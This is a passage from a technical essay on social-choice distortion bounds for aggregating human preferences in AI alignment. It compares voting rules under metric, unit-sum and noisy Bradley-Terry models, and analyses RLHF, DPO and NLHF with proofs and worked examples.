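The factor of 151 depends partly on measuring what people gain instead of what they lose. If each person's loss is 1 minus their utility, the same utilities give a total loss of 100 2/3 under X and 50 2/3 under A, a ratio of about 2. These losses satisfy the triangle inequality, so the metric guarantee holds even though X is nearly worthless to everyone. X leaves 100 people with nothing, and A leaves 50 people with nothing. A is about twice as good as X if the developer cares about total loss, and 151 times as good if the developer cares about total benefit.

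The triangle inequality fails when one group has much more at stake than another. With the same rankings, suppose the 50 supporters of A lose nothing under A and 1 under X or B, while the other 51 people lose 0.005 whatever happens. The total loss is then 0.255 under A and 50.255 under X, or 197 times as much. No metric allows these losses. If someone loses 0.005 under both A and X, the two options are at most 0.01 apart, so nobody else can lose 1 more under X than under A. The relaxed inequality allows these losses only if ρ is at least 10.

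Random dictatorship doesn't solve this problem. It picks A about half the time, so its expected loss is about 100 times the minimum. The ballots are almost symmetric between A and B, and they don't show which half of the voters cares.

The metric assumption fails when some people find two options acceptable and nearly interchangeable while others find them very different. Strong disagreement alone doesn't break it, because two hostile camps can be placed far apart in the same space.

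### What the metric rules guarantee under unit-sum utilities

Some rules with good metric guarantees have no unit-sum guarantee. Maximal lotteries and stable k-lotteries have none because both can pick a shared second choice that is worth nothing. Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head votes, has a metric distortion of 5 but also has no unit-sum guarantee. On the ballots with three equal groups, X wins every head-to-head vote by two to one, so Copeland's rule picks it.

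Plurality Veto, which picks the last option remaining in the veto process, has a metric distortion of 3. Gkatzelis and colleagues show that its unit-sum distortion is at least of order n/m, where n is the number of voters and m the number of options. In a case built the way their proof builds it, there are 10,010 people and 11 options:

- Ten of the options have 1,000 supporters each. All the supporters rank the eleventh option, X, second.
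- The supporters of each of the ten options rank the next one last, going round in a circle.
- Ten more people rank X first, and each of the other options is last for one of them.

Each of the ten options is now the last choice of 1,001 people and the first choice of 1,000. Plurality Veto can pick an option only if at least as many people rank it first as last, so it must pick X. If the 10,000 supporters value only their favourites and the other ten people are indifferent, X has a welfare of 10/11 and each rival has about 1,000.9, or 1,101 times as much. Counting first choices, by comparison, has a unit-sum distortion of at most m², which is 121 here. Plurality Veto fails because supporters of different options veto each other's favourites, leaving an option that hardly anyone wanted but nobody ranked last.

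Random dictatorship always limits the distortion, because it gives every voter's favourite a chance. With m options, a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to that voter, and the rule picks it with probability equal to its share of first choices. The distortion is provably at most m√m.

1. Count only the utility that voters get when the rule picks their own favourite. If an option has a share p of first choices, its supporters' utility from it adds up to at least pn/m, and the rule picks it with probability p. Expected welfare is therefore at least n/m times the sum of all the p². The shares add up to 1, so this sum is at least 1/m, and expected welfare is at least n/m².
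2. Each voter's favourite is also worth at least as much to them as o. The supporters' utilities for their own favourites therefore add up to at least wn over the whole electorate. No supporter's utility exceeds 1, so an option whose supporters have a total utility of T for it has at least T supporters, and the rule picks it with probability at least T/n. Expected welfare is at least the sum of all the T²/n, which is at least w²n/m.
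3. The best option's welfare is wn. Step 1 limits the ratio to wm² and step 2 limits it to m/w. The smaller of these limits is largest when w = 1/√m, where both are m√m.

The ratio really can grow this fast, as Ebadian and colleagues found. Suppose 30,000 people rank 901 options:

- 3,000 people spread their first choices evenly over 300 options and all rank o second. They value their favourite and o at 1/2 each.
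- 27,000 people spread their first choices evenly over another 300 options. Next they rank the 300 options that nobody puts first, and they value all of their top 301 options equally.

Option o has a welfare of 1,500. Random dictatorship never picks o, and it picks each favourite so rarely that its expected welfare is only 0.77, so the ratio of o's welfare to the rule's is about 1,950. Picking an option uniformly at random gives an expected welfare of 33.3 and a ratio of only 45. A rule designed for unit-sum utilities guarantees a ratio of at most 2√m, or about 60 here.

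| Rule | Metric distortion | Unit-sum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 3 | unlimited |
| Stable 2-lottery | 7/3 | unlimited |
| Copeland's rule | 5 | unlimited |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order n/m |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | order m√m |

Random dictatorship does better on typical ballots than on these constructions. In simulations by Ebadian and colleagues, which used noisy copies of one reference ranking, it beat all four fixed-choice scoring rules in almost every setting. Simulations of this kind don't include the carefully arranged second choices that cause the largest losses. But if a developer's options include an obvious compromise, the ballots may come close to that arrangement.

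### Which human values might not fit

Sacred values are a likely source of trouble because some people regard certain acts, such as mocking a religious figure, as wrong whatever the benefit. Suppose one version of an AI system will write such jokes and another won't. A devout user may find the first version intolerable, while many other users would be content with either. The contented users' low dissatisfaction with both versions implies that the two are close together, but the devout user's much greater dissatisfaction with the first implies that they are far apart.

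Single-issue voters cause the same difficulty. Someone who only wants an assistant to give careful medical information may be perfectly satisfied with both a blunt version and a tactful one. In a metric, two options at distance zero from the same person are at the same point, so everyone else would have to be indifferent between them too, but a user who cares about tact is not.

A person may also have no single number for how much they value each option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models an individual as judging decision rules by several priorities, each with its own ranking of the possible rules. In its main example, about whom to save from a runaway trolley, someone may want to save as many people as possible, protect family members and avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. If a thousand strangers are on one track and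 the person's mother is on the other, the person may have no settled answer for a distance to represent. Adding up the priorities with fixed weights would produce a number, but it would assume a trade-off that the person may never have made.

Some of these priorities are global, meaning they apply to the whole rule instead of to single cases. For example, whether a harm is disproportionate depends on how the rule decides other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly global priorities can't be detected from comparisons of single cases, even by a researcher who suspects they exist. People's comparisons of individual AI responses may therefore look orderly while leaving out something they care about. This is a result about a formal model, and it doesn't show how common such priorities are.

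### Evidence that values have a spatial structure

Rankings can show that people's values don't lie on a line or in a plane, but they can't disprove the more general metric assumption. If options lie on a line and voters prefer nearer ones, nobody ranks the middle one of any three options last. The 101-person example passes this test because nobody ranks X last, but the three-way cycle fails because each option is somebody's last choice.

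A plane permits more rankings, but not all. For any two options, the points equally distant from both form a line, and voters on opposite sides of it rank the two in opposite order. Four options produce six such lines, which divide the plane into at most 18 regions, so at most 18 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. With enough ballots, a developer could check whether people's rankings of AI behaviours fit this pattern, allowing for some error.

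Political theorists often assume that voters' preferences lie in a low-dimensional space. Anagnostides and colleagues quote an argument by Edith Elkind and co-authors that two dimensions often approximate these preferences well. The argument rests on the popularity of the Nolan Chart, which plots political views on two axes. That popularity is weak evidence about preferences, and opinions about how an AI system should behave may not follow political lines.

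Anagnostides and colleagues calculated which entrants in the Eurovision Song Contest and Formula One had the lowest worst-case metric distortion, and they were usually the official winners. The calculation assumes that preferences come from distances, so it shows that the official scoring works well if that is true, but doesn't test whether it is.

Finding that people's values fit on a line or a plane would not show how costs grow with distance either. Rankings are the same whether cost is distance, its square or its cube, so ρ would remain unknown. A line or a plane would also not improve every rule's guarantee. Counting first choices has a metric distortion of 2m − 1 even when everyone is on a line, and the two-option example showing that no lottery can guarantee a factor below 2 is also on a line. The guarantee does improve for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates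 the option with the fewest first choices. Its distortion can grow at least like √(log m) in general, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than log log m in a space with few dimensions.

A direct test would need people's costs, measured from a common zero. Researchers could then look for pairs of people who violate the condition on costs, such as one who strongly prefers y to x and another who is happy with both. Kempe doubts that voters can quantify their distance from a politician in an abstract space of positions, though he thinks it reasonable to expect this of software agents with economic goals. People would have much the same difficulty saying how far a chatbot's answer is from their values.

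## Can one rule be safe with or without similar values?

A developer who can't tell whether people's values fit a metric would want one rule with a guarantee either way. Random dictatorship provides this, but when there are many options, its welfare guarantee is weaker than that of picking an option uniformly at random. An obvious remedy is to toss a coin between a rule built for one assumption and a rule built for the other.

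### Why a coin toss between two rules fails

Choosing between the two rules by coin flip keeps at least half of the unit-sum rule's welfare guarantee. The combined rule uses the unit-sum rule half the time, and the other rule can't contribute less than zero welfare because utilities are never negative.

Costs have no such limit. Suppose 100 people are all at distance 1 from option a and 1,000 from option b, so everyone ranks a first. A metric rule always picks a, but the harmonic rule picks b with probability 5/12. Choosing between the two rules with a fair coin picks b 21% of the time, and the expected cost is 209 times that of a. Using the harmonic rule only 1% of the time lowers this factor to 5.2, but it rises to about 4,170 if b is 1,000,000 away. The ballots are the same however far away b is, so no positive probability of picking b is small enough to keep the factor bounded.

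A rule with a finite metric guarantee must always pick an option that everyone ranks first. The harmonic rule and the Stable Lottery Rule don't, because half the time they pick uniformly at random. Their unit-sum proofs rely on that half to give every voter an expected utility of at least 1/m.

### The Truncated Harmonic Rule

Gkatzelis and colleagues showed in 2023 that one lottery can satisfy both standards. Their Truncated Harmonic Rule has constant metric distortion, and its unit-sum distortion is of order √m up to a logarithmic factor. One way to build such a rule starts from an anchor, an option w that is already known to be safe in a metric:

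1. Choose w by Plurality Veto, which has a metric distortion of 3.
2. With probability 1/2, pick w.
3. Otherwise, draw a voter at random, then a position in that voter's ranking with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Pick the option in that position if the voter ranks it above w, and pick w if not.

The truncation removes everything the drawn voter ranks below the anchor, and the rule has no uniform half. In the example with a and b, the anchor is a and nobody ranks anything above it, so the rule always picks a.

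The metric guarantee follows from one use of the triangle inequality. Let o be the best option, and suppose the rule draws voter i and picks b. Voter i likes b at least as much as w, so for any voter j,

$$d(j,b)\;\le\;d(j,o)+d(o,i)+d(i,b)\;\le\;d(j,o)+d(i,o)+d(i,w)$$

Averaged over all i and j, the right-hand side is twice the average cost of o plus the average cost of w. The average cost of w is at most three times that of o, so the sum is at most five times the average cost of o. The rule picks w the other half of the time, so the distortion is at most (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

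For the unit-sum guarantee, let W(x) be the average utility of option x, and let q(x) be the part of W(x) that comes from voters who rank x above w. As before, H_m is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

1. A voter who ranks x in position r values it at 1/r or less. The rule therefore picks x with probability at least q(x)/(2H_m).
2. Voters who rank the best option o below w value w at least as much as o, so q(o) + W(w) is at least W(o). The rule picks w at least half the time and o with probability at least q(o)/(2H_m). Its expected average utility is therefore at least W(o)²/(2H_m).
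3. Let Q be the sum of q(x) over all options other than w. No voter values an option below w more than w itself, so Q + m·W(w) is at least 1. By step 1, the options above w contribute at least Q²/(2mH_m) to the expected utility, and w contributes at least (1 − Q)/(2m). With four or more options, the two together are at least 1/(2mH_m).
4. Step 2 limits the distortion to 2H_m/W(o), and step 3 limits it to 2mH_m·W(o). The smaller limit is largest when W(o) = 1/√m, where both equal 2√m·H_m.

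The harmonic rule's bound was 2√(mH_m), so adding the metric guarantee makes the bound larger by a factor of √H_m. With 1,000 options, the truncated rule's bound is 473 and the harmonic rule's is 173. With 100 options, the truncated rule's bound is 104, which is worse than the 100 that a uniform pick guarantees, so the result matters mainly for long lists. For those, the truncated rule improves on random dictatorship, which fell short by a factor of about 1,950 on the 30,000-person ballots with 901 options. On the same ballots, the truncated rule can't fall short by a factor of more than 443.

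### A profile with one terrible option

Suppose the 100 people who ranked a plain verdict (A), an outline of the main positions (B) and a refusal to answer (C) also consider an insulting reply (D), and all rank it last. Plurality Veto picks B, which becomes the anchor.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Worst factor in cost, if a metric holds | Worst factor in welfare, unit-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
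| Harmonic rule | 26.9% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 18.5% | unlimited | 2.29 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.33 | 7.4 |
| Truncated harmonic rule | 9.6% | 82.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 2.21 | 3.55 |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0% | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| Lottery with the lowest cost factor | 27.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 0% | 1.96 | 2.11 |

Under the harmonic rule, the AI insults the user almost one time in five, although nobody wants that. Truncation removes D and keeps some probability on A and C, which halves the welfare factor of always choosing B.

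The last row is better than the truncated rule on both counts, and random dictatorship is nearly as good. Both worst-case factors come from linear programs, so a developer who already has the ballots can search for the lottery with the best welfare factor while keeping the cost factor below a chosen limit. The general rule is useful when the developer must commit to a procedure before seeing the votes.

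### Pruned Plurality Veto

Gkatzelis and colleagues show that Pruned Plurality Veto, a deterministic rule, has constant metric distortion and unit-sum distortion of order m² for m options. Pruning removes the options that very few people rank first, so the veto process cannot pick them.

One version removes every option with fewer than n/(cm) first choices, where n is the number of voters, m is the number of options and c is a constant above 1, and then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. The winner has at least n/(cm) first choices, while plurality's winner has at least n/m, so the unit-sum distortion is at most cm², compared with m² for plurality.

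The metric proof matches each voter i with a voter j whose favourite i vetoed, using each j only once. This is possible because Plurality Veto gives every option exactly as many vetoes as it has first choices. The winner w was still available when i cast that veto, so i likes w at least as much as j's favourite. Without pruning, j's favourite is at most 2d(j,o) from the best option o, and averaging over all pairs gives the usual factor of 3. With pruning, fewer than 1/c of voters lose their favourite and fall back on another option. The distance from o to some surviving option is at most 2c/(c − 1) times the average distance from voters to o, which limits how far away the fallback can be. The metric distortion is therefore at most 3 + 2/(c − 1).

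The two bounds are 5 and 2m² with c = 2, and 3.2 and 11m² with c = 11. In the earlier case with 10,010 people, Plurality Veto chose an option with ten supporters. Pruning with c = 2 removes every option with fewer than 455 first choices, so one of the widely supported options wins instead.

### When voters name only their top few options

People rarely rank hundreds of options in full. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that being safe when voters have similar values conflicts with being safe when they don't, if each voter ranks only their top t options.

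The conflict is easiest to see with t = 1. An option that nobody names could be arbitrarily far from everyone, so a rule with a finite metric guarantee can't give it any probability. An option that only a small share s of voters name can't get much either. Suppose all the other voters and options are at one point, this option is at distance 1 from that point, and its supporters are halfway between. If the rule picks this option with probability p, the rule's expected cost is at least 1 + 2p(1 − s)/s times the minimum. For a metric guarantee of 3, p can be at most s/(1 − s), which is barely more than s.

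In the 30,000-person ballots, the best option and the 300 widely liked options are nobody's first choice. If people name only their favourites, a rule with metric distortion of 3 can do almost no better than random dictatorship on these ballots. It falls short of the best welfare by a factor of at least 1,940, compared with 45 for picking an option uniformly at random.

The same construction with longer lists shows that any rule with constant metric distortion has unit-sum distortion of at least order (m/t)^(3/2). A rule designed only for unit-sum distortion can reach order m/t, plus a term of order √(m log m), by mixing a uniform pick with harmonic points for the listed options. With 1,000 options and t = 1, these orders are about 32,000 and 1,000. The gap closes when people list about m^(2/3) options, which is 100 out of 1,000. Rules that don't randomise face no such conflict at t = 1,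 because counting first choices gives the best possible order of distortion in both settings.

### Do the newer stable lotteries help?

The lotteries that Cai and colleagues optimised for metric distortion can't have a unit-sum guarantee because, like stable k-lotteries, they fail when voters share a second choice. Suppose N equal groups have different favourites but all rank X second, and the lottery always picks X. Each rival then scores g(1) with the 1/N of voters who rank it first and g(0) with everyone else, where g is the activation function. For large N this average falls below the integral of g unless g is constant, so always picking X meets the stability condition.

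These lotteries can still serve as the anchor in a truncated harmonic rule, because the unit-sum proof above holds for any anchor and the metric proof uses only the anchor's expected cost. Suppose the rule draws w from a lottery with metric distortion D, picks it with probability 1 − ε, and takes the harmonic step with probability ε, where ε ≤ 1/2. The metric distortion is then at most D + 2ε, and with four or more options the unit-sum distortion is at most √m·H_m/ε. With D = 2.1248 and ε = 0.1, people's expected cost stays within 2.33 times the minimum, but the welfare bound is five times weaker than with ε = 1/2.

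No rule with better published guarantees in both settings seems to have appeared since 2023. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) mentions only the result by Gkatzelis and colleagues in its review of work on the two standards together.

### Voters who care about other people

A different approach drops both assumptions about utilities and changes the assumption about how people vote. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, suppose that people rank options partly by their own utility and partly by what the options do for everyone. A voter with public spirit γ, between 0 and 1, ranks option a by

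$$(1-\gamma)\,u(a)+\gamma\,W(a)$$

where u(a) is the voter's own utility and W(a) is the average utility of all voters. The utilities can be any non-negative numbers.

In the example where a dissenter values their option at a million units but loses by 99 votes to 1, that option has an average utility of 10,000. If the other 99 people have a γ of only 0.001, the option is worth 10 to them and their own favourite about 1, so they vote for the dissenter's option.

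In general, the share s of voters who prefer a to b limits how much better b can be:

1. A voter who prefers a to b has (1 − γ)u(a) + γW(a) ≥ γW(b), because the voter's own utility for b is at least zero.
2. Adding this up over those voters and dividing by n gives (1 − γ)W(a) + sγW(a) ≥ sγW(b), since their combined utility for a can't exceed everyone's.
3. Therefore W(b) is at most 1 + (1 − γ)/(γs) times W(a).

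A Condorcet winner, with s above 1/2 against every rival, has a distortion of at most 2/γ − 1. The winner under Copeland's rule may only beat a third option that beats the best one, so the bound applies twice and the distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)². This equals 5, the rule's metric distortion, when γ is about 0.62. Rules that give points for positions do worse, because their distortion always grows at least as fast as √m.

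Flanigan and colleagues study only fixed choices, because they see political obstacles to random ones. Their inequality also gives a bound for maximal lotteries, since it implies that an option preferred to o by a share s of voters has at least γs times the welfare of o. A draw from a maximal lottery beats o at least half the time on average, so the lottery's distortion is at most 2/γ. With γ = 0.1, the bound is 20 for maximal lotteries and 361 for Copeland's rule. Under the unit-sum assumption, maximal lotteries do very badly when voters share a second choice that nobody values. Such a second choice can't be common here, because people who value two options at nothing would rank the one with more benefit for others higher.

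The guarantee weakens but still holds when some voters are selfish. With γ = 0.5, Copeland's bound is 9 if everyone is public-spirited and 25 if a quarter of voters are not. The guarantee also weakens gradually if people misjudge the average utilities. But Flanigan and colleagues prove that with three or more options, any reasonable rule other than a dictatorship will sometimes choose a worse option after voters become more public-spirited. They show, however, that the worst case improves under every rule when everyone's γ rises equally.

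Whether the model fits depends on what voters know. Flanigan and colleagues recommend deliberation, in which people hear how a decision affects others before they vote, and cite evidence that it increases public spirit. Someone who compares chatbot answers alone has much less information. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to votes on which projects to fund from a fixed budget. In that setting, distortion falls to a constant if voters can rank enough bundles of projects.

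### Voters who mark strong preferences

Ballots can also record some strength of feeling. Anson Kahng and co-authors proposed a ranking on which a voter can mark any step between neighbouring options as a strong preference, and studied it with unit-sum utilities. Abbaszadeh and colleagues study the same ballot under the metric assumption. A voter strongly prefers a to b if a is at most α times as far away as b, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, a strong preference means that a is at least twice as close as b.

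The marks help only if everyone uses them whenever they apply. If voters may leave them out, an unmarked ballot carries no more information than a ranking, and the best distortion for fixed choices stays at 3. If marking is compulsory, an unmarked step shows that two neighbouring options are fairly similar in cost. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that a fixed choice must then still have a distortion of at least

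$$1+2\max\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}{1+\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}\Big)$$

For α = 1/2, the limit is 2 with two options, 2.2 with four and 2.88 with ten. The benefit fades as the number of options grows because many moderate steps can add up to a large difference without any single step qualifying for a mark. The paper's rule does much better than 3 when every voter's first strong preference comes near the top of the ranking, as it would if people see a few answers as good and the rest as bad.

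Marks for strength improve the metric guarantee but still depend on the metric assumption, because α compares distances. Latifian and colleagues used approval thresholds with unit-sum utilities, and *Improved metric distortion via threshold approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2025) develops a metric counterpart. A developer unsure which assumption holds could therefore collect threshold approvals and use them under either one.

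## What changes when people's comparisons are partly random?

The guarantees so far assume that people rank consistently, so someone who finds one response barely better than another ranks it higher every time. Real annotators are less consistent. The same person may choose differently between two nearly equal answers on different days, but will reject an answer they find appalling both times. How often people waver between two options therefore depends on how much the difference matters to them.

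### How noise reveals strength

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives this idea a formula. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x over y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Utilities here lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably people pick the option they value more.

| Difference in utility | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
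|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 92.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

If one person judged the same pairs many times, their answers would reveal all their utilities, apart from a constant added to every option. Developers usually get only a few comparisons from each person, sometimes just one, so they must work with the share of people who pick x over y. That share still gives some information about strength of preference.

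With exact ballots and no common scale, the rule with the best guarantee settled a 99-to-1 vote by a fair coin flip, because the 99 might hardly care which option won. If the 99 value x at 0.01 and y at 0, while the dissenter values y at 1 and x at 0, then with partly random comparisons and β = 5, x gets only about 51% of the votes. For x to get 99%, people would have to value it more than y by at least 0.9 on average.

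Noise also removes the worst failure of maximal lotteries, which is choosing a compromise that nobody values. In the 101-person example, the vague statement X won every head-to-head vote because the supporters of A and B, who cared only about their favourites, all ranked it second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each group splits evenly between X and the other group's favourite because it values neither. With β = 5, X gets about 26% of the vote against each rival. Any maximal lottery then picks A or B, both of which have the highest possible welfare.

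### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of options

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this into a general bound. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1, which need not add up to a fixed total, and answers one or more comparisons. The rule uses only these answers, and the bound applies when there are enough of them to estimate the vote share for every pair.

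If the probability of picking x rose linearly with the difference in utility, the vote share would directly give the difference in average utility, and majority votes would find the best option. The Bradley-Terry curve isn't straight, but it lies between two straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2, the amount by which the probability of picking the better option exceeds one half when the difference in utility is as large as possible.

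1. If a person values x at least as much as y, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. The probability of picking x therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)).
2. If the person values y more, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at differences of −1 and 0. The probability of picking x minus 1/2 is then at most s(u(x) − u(y)), a negative number.
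3. Since s is never larger than β/4, both limits are at most (β/4)u(x) − s·u(y). Averaging over everyone gives the same inequality for vote shares and average utilities:

$$R(x,y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(x)-s\,W(y)$$

4. A maximal lottery p wins at least half the time against the best option o. Putting p in place of x and o in place of y gives 0 ≤ (β/4)W(p) − s·W(o).

The distortion is therefore at most β/(4s), which works out as

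$$K(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

K is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 10 at β = 20. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic β from how often a person picks their worst option over their best. If that happens 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and K is 2.34. With exact rankings of 100 options, the Stable Lottery Rule guaranteed only a factor of 20.

The guarantee improves as people become less reliable, because a flatter curve is closer to a straight line. But more data is needed to tell which option people prefer. If everyone values x at 0.1 more than y, about 1,600 comparisons put x's share two standard errors above one half when β = 1. When β = 0.1, x's share is only 50.25%, and the same confidence takes about 160,000 comparisons.

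### Where the information runs out

No rule can improve on K when each person answers one comparison and there are many options. Suppose 2.5% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other option at 0.01. With β = 5, the minority votes for a almost every time, and the majority votes against it just over 51% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of options splits 50 to 50. Option a has an average utility of 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the others' 0.0098.

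Because all the shares are equal, swapping a's label with another option's doesn't change the data. Any rule must give some option a probability of at most 1/m, and that option could be a. As m grows and the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches K.

The argument weakens if each person answers two comparisons. Someone who picks a over two different rivals is slightly more likely to belong to the minority. If a person's answers are independent given their utilities, 25.6% of people would pick a both times in this example, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. An elaborate rule could use this difference to identify a. For two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for rules that give an option at most a 1/m chance if it loses to every other option head to head. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count satisfy this condition.

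Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in certain models where utility depends linearly on features of each response. Knowing the distribution would make it possible to pursue aims other than maximising total welfare, such as avoiding outcomes that half the people hate. One comparison each is not enough for that aim because it cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split between strong opposing views, a difference that does not affect total welfare. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

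### Rules that rely on pairs overtake rules that rely on first choices

Neither the Borda count nor Copeland's rule has a unit-sum guarantee when rankings are exact. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proves that with noisy rankings, both have a distortion of at most 2K(β), however many options there are. The paper uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by drawing a person's first choice, then their second from the remaining options, and so on.

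For Copeland's rule, let w be the winner and o the best option. Either w beats o, in which case the inequality above gives a factor of K, or w beats some option y that beats o. Applying the inequality twice would give K², but a closer look gives 2K:

1. If y has at least half of o's welfare, then w has at least 1/K of y's welfare, so o is at most 2K times as good as w.
2. Otherwise, compare w with an imaginary option worth nothing to anybody. Having some value raises w's share against y by at most (β/4)W(w), so the worthless option would get at least 1/2 − (β/4)W(w) against y.
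3. Against y, o gets at most half the votes, but it must get at least s(W(o) − W(y)) more than the worthless option. So W(o) − W(y) is at most K·W(w). As y has less than half of o's welfare, o is again at most 2K times as good as w.

At β = 5, 2K is 5.07. Gölz and colleagues had shown that Borda's distortion is at most K², or 6.4, and their lower bound for Borda is about 3.5. Maximal lotteries therefore still have an advantage over Borda, but a much smaller one than lotteries have over fixed choices when rankings are exact.

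It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that a deterministic rule using vote shares rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large, compared with 0.5β for maximal lotteries. Nobody has found the lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can achieve.

In practice, developers often round comparisons by taking a majority vote among several annotators for each pair, then train on the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to such labels amounts to Copeland's rule. A split of 51 to 49 then counts as much as one of 99 to 1, so the labels lose the information about strength of preference that the noise supplied.

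| Rule | Exact rankings, unit-sum utilities | Noisy answers, utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | unlimited | K(β), about β/2 |
| Copeland's rule | unlimited | at most 2K(β), about β |
| Borda count | unlimited | at most 2K(β), about β |
| Plurality | order m² | at least about half of e^β or m, whichever is smaller |
| Plurality Veto | at least order n/m | at least (β ln m)/6 for a middle range of β |
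| Random dictatorship | order m√m | order m |

Random dictatorship loses its advantage because noise makes first choices unreliable when there are many options. Suppose everybody values one option at 1 and all the others at 0. With β = 5 and 20 options, 89% of people rank the good option first. With 1,000 options, only 13% do, since each of the 999 bad ones has a small chance of coming first by accident. Random dictatorship then achieves 13% of the best possible welfare, while a maximal lottery always picks the good option because that option wins every pairwise comparison by 99 to 1.

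For large β, random dictatorship again rarely picks a shared second choice, because almost nobody names it first. Alipour and Goyal show that this option's welfare can be nearly m − 1 times what random dictatorship achieves.

Plurality is vulnerable to vote-splitting, where many equally good options divide the first choices and an option with a small devoted following wins. The case against Plurality Veto is weaker than the table may suggest, because Plurality Veto's lower bound exceeds Copeland's upper bound only when there are more than about 400 options.

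When costs are distances in a metric space, the change is similar. Alipour and Goyal summarise earlier work by Mohak Goyal and Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, in which Copeland's rule has a better distortion guarantee with noisy voters than with exact ones, while random dictatorship and Plurality Veto do worse. Plurality Veto's distortion can grow with the number of options. The proof that random dictatorship has distortion 3 assumes that each voter's first choice is at least as close to them as the best option, and a noisy first choice may not be. Voters in the earlier work's model respond to the ratio between two distances instead of the difference, so doubling a voter's distance to every option does not change their choice probabilities.

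### When the policy must stay close to an existing model

Developers train a language model from a reference model and penalise or limit the new policy's distance from it, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities. Moving from an even split between two responses to always giving one of them produces a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. In this setting, distortion compares the trained policy with the best policy inside the same limit.

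Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, plays the head-to-head game between whole policies that respect the limit. Its distortion is still at most K(β), whatever the reference model, the limit or the choice of pairs that people compare. The earlier proof needs almost no change. The opponent can choose the best allowed policy, so the NLHF policy wins at least half the time against it, and the inequality then gives the bound. The proof requires only that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Gölz and colleagues show that the result also holds for training with a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

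Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally fits one score to each response, as if one person had made all the comparisons, and then trains the policy towards high scores. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by the share of comparisons they won, which is a Borda count weighted by how often each rival came up. This follows because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had, and the prediction rises with the score. In the analysis of Gölz and colleagues, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF and has the same distortion.

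With no limit on how far the policy can move, both methods put all the probability on the Borda winner, so the bound of 2K applies. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in β. An example with β = 10 follows the construction that Gölz and colleagues use:

- A small group, 0.045% of people, values response b at 1 and everything else at 0.
- Everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and a third response, z, at 1.
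- Nearly all the comparisons that people see pit a or b against z, but the reference model never produces z. It gives a and b with equal probability.

Both a and b almost always lose to z. Response b wins 0.050% of these comparisons, because of the small group, and a wins 0.035%, so b gets the higher score. Training then moves the policy to b, which has an average utility of 0.00045, when it could have moved to a, which has 0.1. That is about 220 times higher, while K(10) is only 5. If people compared a with b directly, 73% would pick a, and NLHF uses that percentage no matter how rarely the pair comes up.

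The example depends on people judging responses that the reference model doesn't give. Developers who sample both responses from the model they are training avoid most of this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, and Alipour and Goyal expect it to do better in that case. The exponential bound therefore raises more concern about reusing comparisons collected from other systems than about RLHF in general.

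RLHF can do worse still if the choice of one response in a pair affects which response it is compared with. Suppose three equal groups value a first response at 1/3, and a second response is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the others. Average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325, yet with β = 5 the second response wins 50.9% of the votes. A long chain of such steps can bring average utility arbitrarily close to zero, while each response narrowly beats the one before it. If people mostly compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise along the chain and RLHF picks the last and worst response, so no function of β limits the loss.

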